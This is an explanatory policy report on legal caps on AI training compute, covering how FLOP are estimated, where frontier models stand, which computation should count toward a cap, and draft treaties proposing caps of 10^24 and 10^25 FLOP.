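# Setting training-compute caps for AI near the level of present frontier models

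## What a training-compute cap is and where today's models stand

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the total number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a single AI model. It applies to every developer, whatever the model is for. During training, computers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. For the largest language models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months.

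Existing AI laws use similar numbers to decide which developers must report to a regulator or test their models, which is milder than a cap. Outright caps appear in draft treaties and policy plans, usually between 10^24 and 10^27 operations (10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros). The most heavily trained models of 2026 exceed most of these caps and fall just short of the highest.

### Counting the operations

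The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. A cap on FLOP/s would restrict the size of the computer, but a developer could get round it by running a smaller computer for longer.

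For most language models a short formula gives the total:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, including repeats. The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, which adds four. *Estimation* sets out this method and is published by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of training compute.

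Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both inputs: 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula needs a correction for many newer models, which have a "mixture of experts" design. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model underneath the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and its developers reported 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much, and would wrongly place the model above a 10^25 threshold.

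### From chips to FLOP

When a developer publishes neither N nor D, an outsider can still work from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for memory or for data from other chips, and Epoch AI estimates that utilisation is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without technical details, but its training compute can be estimated with this method. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a rated speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the usual 16-bit format, so the cluster would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days at full speed. At a utilisation of one third, the total is 2.1 × 10^25,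 which is also Epoch AI's estimate.

The same arithmetic gives a scale for judging any proposed cap. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilisation, it delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. In 29 days, or 2.5 million seconds, one H100 performs about 10^21 operations, and a thousand H100s perform about 10^24.

| Training run | H100s needed for 29 days | H100s needed for 145 days | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
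|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 200 | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 2,000 | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 20,000 | $140 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | $1.4 billion |

The rental price is only illustrative and excludes staff, failed runs and experiments. It roughly agrees with MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which puts a run of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence.) The second column explains why Transformer gives a figure of at least 200,000 GPUs for a run of 10^27 FLOP, rather than a million. A fifth as many GPUs are enough if the run lasts five times as long or uses faster chips.

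Assumptions about utilisation can change such figures a good deal. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is correct if the chips run at their full rated speed. At 40 percent utilisation, they would need almost five years.

Newer chips are faster, so analysts measure fleets in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If all of it were used to train one model, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 41 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, though a company also needs its chips for experiments and for serving customers. A million-chip run is therefore large even for the biggest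 developers, but possible.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

A training-compute cap is an amount of compute that no training run may exceed. A developer may exceed a reporting threshold but then takes on duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model. One agreement can contain both. MIRI's draft agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires a declaration, advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

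All the compute thresholds in current law allow developers to train models above them, as did two earlier US federal rules. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. It was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, and President Trump revoked it on taking office. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, also uses 10^26. Developers above that threshold must publish transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents, and the largest of them must also publish a safety framework. A federal rule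 of January 2025, since withdrawn, controlled the export of the trained parameters of models above 10^26, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025).

The number of models expected to cross these thresholds is a reason not to reuse one as a cap, even though legislators have already accepted them. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by the middle of 2025 and could not rule out another 22. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A cap at 10^25 would have made all of the 33 identified models illegal to train, whereas leaving the EU's threshold at that level would, at worst, make too many companies do paperwork. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that experts and member governments wanted the EU figure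 updated and that the European Commission had not committed to doing so.

Draft treaties tend to set their first thresholds lower than the laws do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose first thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some of the proposals would ban training above that threshold, while others would require an inspection.

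### Why compute stands in for capability

People propose compute limits because they worry about what AI models can do. MIRI concedes that a limit on capabilities would be better if anyone could write one. But developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and that may be too late for the dangers a cap addresses.

A developer can work out C before a large run begins, because it has to choose the size of the model and the amount of data and book the chips in advance, so it is unlikely to cross a threshold by accident. C is also a single number that two parties can calculate separately and compare. Outsiders can check it because the chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. Compute also tracks cost, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, so a high threshold does not restrict universities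 and small companies.

Other measures do worse on these counts. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler compared several in an influential 2024 paper on training-compute thresholds. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler found architecture and training algorithms hard to quantify and knew of no objective or standard way to measure data quality. The number of parameters is easy to state and rises with compute, but is harder to monitor.

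How well compute tracks danger is more doubtful. The evidence for a link begins with scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that, during GPT-3's development, smaller models could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress until answers become fully correct. The article answers that for many tasks only the fully correct result matters. This seems right for the abilities at issue here, since a cyberattack plan that almost works still fails. But if so, a drafter cannot use the smooth curve of prediction error to predict how much compute will produce a dangerous ability. MIRI says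 that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher.

Heim and Koessler recommended compute as an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same position and warns against treating the threshold as an end in itself. A filter can be crude because testing will clear any harmless model it catches, and the developer can then carry on. A cap has no second stage, so a harmless model above the line is never built, and a dangerous one below it is unrestricted unless another rule applies. Much of the literature in favour of compute thresholds is therefore weaker support for a cap than it first appears. The arguments about measurement and verification apply fully to a cap, but the argument from correlation applies only to the extent that a drafter will accept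 mistakes in both directions.

### Effective compute

One cause of such mistakes is that researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so a given level of capability takes less and less training compute. These improvements are called gains in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites earlier research estimating that efficiency doubles every nine months, and more recent estimates are faster. At the nine-month rate, efficiency improves fourfold in eighteen months. A model then trained with 10^25 FLOP would have required 4 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of that period, and this larger figure is its effective compute. An inspector who counted the operations the chips performed would still find only 10^25.

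Raw FLOP is thus easier to verify, but effective compute is closer to what a cap is meant to limit. The multiplier that converts one to the other is known only from statistical estimates, which differ widely.

### Where the models stand

For most leading models, the raw count is also an estimate. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, explains the confidence grades given to these estimates. There should be a 90 percent chance that a "confident" figure is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. If a company disclosed that it had trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days, the estimate would be graded "confident".

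When a company discloses nothing useful, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute by comparing its scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0 × 10^24. The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would predict.

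Disclosure has worsened as models have grown. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found in December 2026 that no developer had reported the training compute of any model in her timeline of leading systems, and that almost none of those from the past year had even a rough outside estimate. She notes that the companies know the figures, since they need them for regulatory reporting.

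GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a partial exception. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times count of "nearly an octillion" (10^27) calculations for its training. The same count gives 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018 and a fifty-million-fold increase since, which implies about 9 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model and release date | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a 29-day run | Basis | Source |
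|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21,000 | Estimate from reported hardware and duration | Epoch AI |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16,000 | Estimate from test scores | Epoch AI |
| Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024 (open weights) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 18,000 | Parameters and data | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (open weights) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38,000 | Parameters and data | Epoch AI |
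| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (open weights) | about 4 × 10^24 | 4,000 | Estimate | MIRI |
| Grok-3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460,000 | Estimate from hardware, training time and company statements | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64,000 | Estimate from test scores | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Undisclosed; probably above 10^25 | – | Inferred from capability and the developer's resources | Epoch AI |
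| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150,000 | Speculative estimate | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500,000 | Estimate | Epoch AI |
| gpt-oss-120B, August 2025 (open weights) | about 5 × 10^24 | 5,000 | Estimate | MIRI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Undisclosed; less than GPT-4.5 | – | Estimate | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 9 × 10^26 | 900,000 | Newspaper figure | Parekh |
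| Most other leading models of the past year | Undisclosed | – | No estimate | Ritchie |

The error bands are wide enough to make a legal difference. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is graded speculative, and the full error band for that grade runs from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which contains three of the four caps in the chip table. Epoch AI's own reasoning narrows the range to between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, but the model could still be on either side of 10^26.

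Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are spread across the lower part of the range. Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4 are above 10^25, while DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are between 10^24 and 10^25. Anyone can count a downloaded model's parameters, but calculating its training compute also requires the amount of training data, which outsiders know only if the developer discloses it.

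The training compute of frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given date, has grown fast but unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold every 17 months. It notes that OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, until GPT-5 broke the pattern. Training compute grew about 43-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, or roughly threefold a year. The first model estimated above 10^26 was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

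No model is publicly known to have passed 10^27 FLOP of training compute. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is still Grok 4, at half that amount. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a RAND Forecasting Initiative question, asks whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. A developer's statement will settle the question or, if there is none, Epoch AI's estimate will.

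GPT-6 Astra is so close to the line of 10^27 operations that rounding may determine whether it has crossed it. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that they were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Each is roughly as fast as 2.5 H100s in the same number format. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 of them would take about 104 days to perform 9 × 10^26 operations, a plausible length for a training run, and another 12 days to reach 10^27. OpenAI has not published the duration. If the true total is little more than a tenth above the newspaper's figure, the model is over the line, and even estimates with Epoch AI's most confident grade can be off by a factor of three. Because so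 many other recent models are undisclosed, outsiders cannot rule out that some developer has already crossed it.

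## Deciding which computation counts toward the cap

The formula C = 6 × N × D gives the compute used in one training run, but few leading models come from a single run. Developers train a model on a large body of text, train it again on selected tasks, and often use other models to write its training data or grade its answers. A cap needs a rule for how much of this computation counts toward the model's total, and that rule can matter more than the number in the cap. A small model trained on a large model's outputs may count as 5 × 10^23 FLOP under one proposal and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 600 times as much, under another.

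### What goes wrong when a rule leaves something out

All the proposals count the main run, also called pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. The main official attempt to settle the remaining details is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Chips often calculate the same intermediate result twice to save memory. The Commission lets developers leave out the repeats, although an inspector who took the total from the chips would count them. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error. That does little harm in a law about reporting, but under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer who estimated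 8 × 10^23 could have used 1.04 × 10^24 and broken the law without knowing it.

If a cap ignored post-training, a developer could stop the main run just below the cap and do the rest of the training as post-training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that President Biden's executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. This ambiguity has become more serious since developers began using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that were graded well.

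Counting reasoning training toward the cap closes the legal gap, but the total still understates the effect of that training, because a FLOP of it has lately added more capability than a FLOP of pre-training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard competition mathematics. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch AI judges that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. Some of the gain came from o1 using more compute as it answered. The score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

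Counting every small piece of fine-tuning would be impractical. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed more than a million at the end of 2024, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, either at once or cumulatively. They start from a scaling law in which prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they treat a 2 percent fall as the smallest reliable improvement. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15. Under this rule, the training that probably turned GPT-4o into o1 would not have counted. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, including a training method that greatly improved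 a model's performance with 0.1 to 1 percent of its pre-training compute.

MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), limits post-training with a fixed number instead of a percentage. It would forbid any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its cap on new models. It counts all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these have open weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them but can stop people from making large changes to them. A run of 10^23 FLOP needs about 100 H100s for 29 days. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, only MIRI's has a numerical limit on post-training.

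A percentage limit, unlike a fixed one, allows the most additional compute to whoever starts with the strongest model, which is the opposite of what a cap should do. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 15 percent is 4.5 × 10^25. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows even more to outside companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original compute, which here is 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit of 10^23. MIRI's limit would also have ruled out R1-Zero's reinforcement learning if DeepSeek had begun it after the agreement, since a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

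Synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model, shifts computation from the training run to an earlier step. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, which is a third of the computation of training on one. Generating the data therefore takes more computation than training on it when the model that generates it has more than three times as many active parameters as the model being trained. A rule that leaves out this step can miss most of the computation behind a small model. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25 percent of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, including rejected text, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers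 may be unable to tell it from other public text.

Generating synthetic data usually takes much less compute than training the model that generates it. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and gains much of the benefit of the teacher's training without repeating it. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce compute by a factor of up to about ten, but they caution that their estimates come from experiments run for other purposes. A cap that counts only the student's training run therefore allows students with abilities the cap was meant to prevent.

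Regulators have not agreed on whether to count the compute used to train teacher models. The Commission's draft guidelines supported counting it, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, but the final version exempts it. *Practical Principles* argues that accounting standards may achieve little unless they close this gap. Once a cap is in force, nobody may train a new teacher above it, so the only teachers above the cap are models that already exist. There are dozens of these for a cap of 10^24 or 10^25, and perhaps none for a cap of 10^27.

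Developers also train models that they discard. The European Commission excludes failed experiments that yield only lessons for the researchers, while *Practical Principles* would count discarded branches so that developers cannot hide much of a project. Suppose a developer trains twenty models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and keeps the best. The project takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but the surviving model is under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The larger figure suits a law that identifies well-funded developers. A cap, however, is meant to limit what one model can do, and the nineteen rejected models add little to the twentieth apart from what the researchers learned. This argument for excluding the rejected models works only when people make the selection. Software can train many variants and select among them automatically, which is itself a form of training, and Scher and colleagues count large searches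 of this kind if the searches update a model's parameters.

A drafter must also decide what counts as one operation. Chips can handle numbers in formats from 64 bits down to 4, and they generally calculate faster with shorter ones. A cap that applied only to 16-bit operations would leave 8-bit training unlimited, and a cap that counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation would allow twice as many of them. The European Commission counts every operation equally. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the total number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, so using short numbers never brings the count below the actual number of operations.

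### Tracing a model's ancestry

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, offers a single rule that settles most of these choices. He sets it out in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany a 2025 essay and propose a cap of 10^27 FLOP together with a limit on running speed. The rule relies on what he calls the "compute causal graph", a map of all the computation that influenced a model. A regulator would build it as follows:

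1. Start with an output of the model and find every digital computation that could have changed it by giving a different result. If there is doubt about a computation's influence, include it.
2. Follow these influences back through the model's training, including fine-tuning and the preparation of data.
3. Where another AI model produced some of the data, trace that model's training in the same way, and continue to any models behind it.
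4. Stop on any path where a human made a significant change to the input.

A model's training compute is the total compute that went into making it. For a model trained on human writing, this is the compute used to train it. A fine-tuned model's total also includes the compute of its base model, and a distilled model's total includes that of its teacher. Compute used for trial models that people discard on their own judgement does not count.

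Aguirre does not define a "significant change". The web now contains a lot of machine-written text that people have selected or lightly edited. If selection and light editing are not significant enough to end the tracing, training a model on even one paragraph by GPT-4 adds all 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of GPT-4's training to that model's count. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would then forbid almost any new model trained on recent web pages, however small. The rule also adds the same amount of training compute whether a teacher model wrote a thousandth of the data or all of it.

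David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, had proposed a similar count in 2023, as part of a plan in which the cap would move on a schedule. His rules trace the computation behind a model back to September 2021, through its base models and any models that may have written its training data. Aguirre's count uses human changes instead of a date. Dalrymple's rules also include a safe harbour, which frees a developer from further tracing if the model starts from random numbers and learns only from data that provably existed before September 2021. At that time, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, the web held far less machine-written text.

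A date is easier to check than the significance of an edit, because archives can show when a document existed. But a model trained only on old data lacks information about later events, and that disadvantage grows every year. Developers who want newer data must trace its origins, which is difficult for web text.

Davidad also proposed "standard FLOPs", which weight each multiplication by its number format: 0.7 for 4-bit, 1.0 for 8-bit, 1.2 for 16-bit, 1.3 for 32-bit and 1.33 for 64-bit. He considered the weights negotiable and wanted evidence for them, such as comparisons between training runs that differ only in format. The highest weight is less than twice the lowest, so the choice of format affects the total much less than the choice about teachers does.

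### One small model under each rule

Consider a student model with 25 billion parameters that trains on 3.33 trillion tokens, all of them written by a teacher with 500 billion active parameters. The student's run takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP:

6 × (2.5 × 10^10) × (3.33 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

The teacher used two FLOP per active parameter to write each token, which adds nearly seven times as much:

2 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.33 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

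Training the teacher on human writing took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The student's weights start as random numbers. The same developer made both models, and the text is not public.

| Rule | FLOP counted | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run only | 5 × 10^23 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scher and colleagues | 5 × 10^23 | Allowed if inspectors approve | Allowed | Allowed |
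| European Commission | 3.8 × 10^24 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, tenfold adjustment | 5 × 10^24 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| *Practical Principles* | 3.0 × 10^26 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Aguirre | 3.0 × 10^26 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| davidad, all work in 16-bit format | 3.6 × 10^26 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to handle distillation. One is to lower the threshold tenfold, which is the same as multiplying the student's compute by ten. The table shows the effect. The other is to regulate any student model whose teacher is above the threshold, which would forbid this student under the caps of 10^24 and 10^25.

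Some of the results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the teacher wrote three tokens for every one the developer kept, the Commission's count would rise to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the middle cap. The Commission's count would fall to 5 × 10^23 if the text were public. *Practical Principles* exempts the compute behind existing open resources, so its count would drop to 3.8 × 10^24 if the teacher were another developer's open-weight model.

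Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which leaves out both the teacher's training and the writing of the data. Their draft uses inspection to deal with distillation. Before approving a run of this size, inspectors see the developer's code and data and check that it uses only approved techniques, so they could refuse to let this student train. If the student were an existing model, inspectors wouldn't need to make that judgement, because 5 × 10^23 FLOP is five times the limit on post-training.

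The broad rules match the student's likely abilities better, but they are harder to verify. An inspector can check the student's 5 × 10^23 FLOP against the activity of the chips. To count the other 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the inspector must know which model generated the data and how its developer trained it, which the chips do not record. *Practical Principles* recommends itemised, auditable reports, as in financial accounting. A country with strong regulators could run such a system, but rival states would have to trust each other's reports or open their training data to foreign inspectors, as MIRI's draft requires.

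### Computation after training

None of these counts includes inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos report that increasing inference compute 100- to 1,000-fold can usually substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute. Gains then tend to level off, except in mathematics and coding, where a 100,000- to million-fold increase in inference compute can substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. On these figures, a model trained just under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could use extra inference compute to match, on some tasks, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that uses an ordinary amount. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the same two numbers as an illustration, and finds that none of the EU's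 threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice mentions inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that whether a model exceeded the limit would then depend on how somebody used it. This is a problem for a reporting threshold and a bigger one for a cap, because compliance with a cap must be determined before training begins. The essay suggests that a second, smaller threshold might make the approach workable. Aguirre would avoid the conversion by regulating inference separately, through a limit on running speed.

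Heavy inference has limits too. It makes every answer more expensive, so a developer would struggle to offer it to many users. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute without substantial further research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring under a cap. These limits matter less if a model is dangerous with ordinary amounts of inference. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on just a few, and concludes that it is far easier to prevent such models from being trained than to contain them afterwards.

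Direct control of inference remains difficult. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. Monitors can currently tell training from inference by the pattern of work on the chips, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model generates attempts and then learns from them. Tools such as web search and coding software also make a model more capable without adding training compute.

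### The case against counting, and the replies

Critics had questioned compute thresholds as a whole before reasoning models arrived. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and argued that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She also argued that thresholds ignore improvements made while a model is running. OpenAI released o1 two months later, and results since then have supported her on this point. Training compute still appears to matter, however. Epoch AI notes that reasoning training works only on a strong pre-trained model, and expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that use the most compute.

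Pistillo and Villalobos accept many of the same facts and propose fixes. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend thresholds as one tool among many, supplemented by capability tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls thresholds the best available means of reducing the burden of AI regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that they may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well. These replies mostly defend thresholds that trigger scrutiny. *Pitfalls* says that rules restricting what developers may do with a model would need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change over time, and a cap is stricter than any rule it discusses.

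MIRI concedes that the effects of post-training and inference are uncertain and that counting rules need more work, but replies that compute tracks capability better when an agreement also restricts research into new algorithms. Its draft agreement restricts such research and bars monitored runs from using techniques that are not on an approved list. This would slow the discovery of new ways to get more from each FLOP, but the accuracy of the cap would then depend on enforcing a second prohibition that is harder to measure.

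## Caps of 10^24 and 10^25, below today's frontier

Two draft treaties would cap training compute at 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and about a nine-hundredth of the newspaper figure for GPT-6 Astra. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI, wrote one in 2023, and MIRI published the other in November 2025. A comparison of proposals also lists a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but the paper that figure comes from does not clearly propose one.

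The formula C = 6 × N × D gives an estimate of what each cap would allow. With 15 trillion tokens of text, about as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1, a developer could train a model with 11 billion active parameters under a cap of 10^24, or one with 111 billion under a cap of 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion, so only the higher cap would allow another model like it.

### A ban on owning models as well as training them

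*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP. Member countries would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above it, civilian or military. The draft makes no exception for existing models, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which was already on the market and had been trained with 21 times the permitted compute. The ban would now also apply to anyone who keeps a downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek-R1, and no government could find all of those copies.

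Regulation starts much lower, at a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two thresholds must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, risk assessments and information security rules. One H100 can perform 10^21 FLOP in about a month, at a rental cost of roughly $1,400. Training a model with one billion parameters on 167 billion tokens takes the same amount of compute. The rule would therefore cover many small models and their users.

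The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of training compute, so it does not rely on the cap alone. However, its definition of FLOP counts 32-bit operations, while developers do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the definition would exclude most of a modern training run.

The treaty does not explain the choice of 10^24. Miotti (2025) gives reasons in *Taking control*, but most date from 2023 because the paper addresses the UK's AI Safety Summit of that November. Miotti describes 10^24 FLOP as about the size of ChatGPT. This must mean ChatGPT's original model, since GPT-4, which paying subscribers were using by then, was far larger. Miotti cites GPT-4's score in the top tenth on the bar exam and a prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. The paper also cites a 1998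 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected computers to match the human brain in the 2020s.

These are reasons to worry about AI, but not reasons to set the cap at 10^24 in particular. Moravec's forecast concerns the speed of computers, while a cap limits the total number of operations. The exam results come from a model well above 10^24, so they would support a cap of 10^25 just as well. Miotti's more useful argument is that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP, so a cap there would affect few developers. However, a plan Miotti co-wrote in 2025 puts the ban at 10^27, according to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*.

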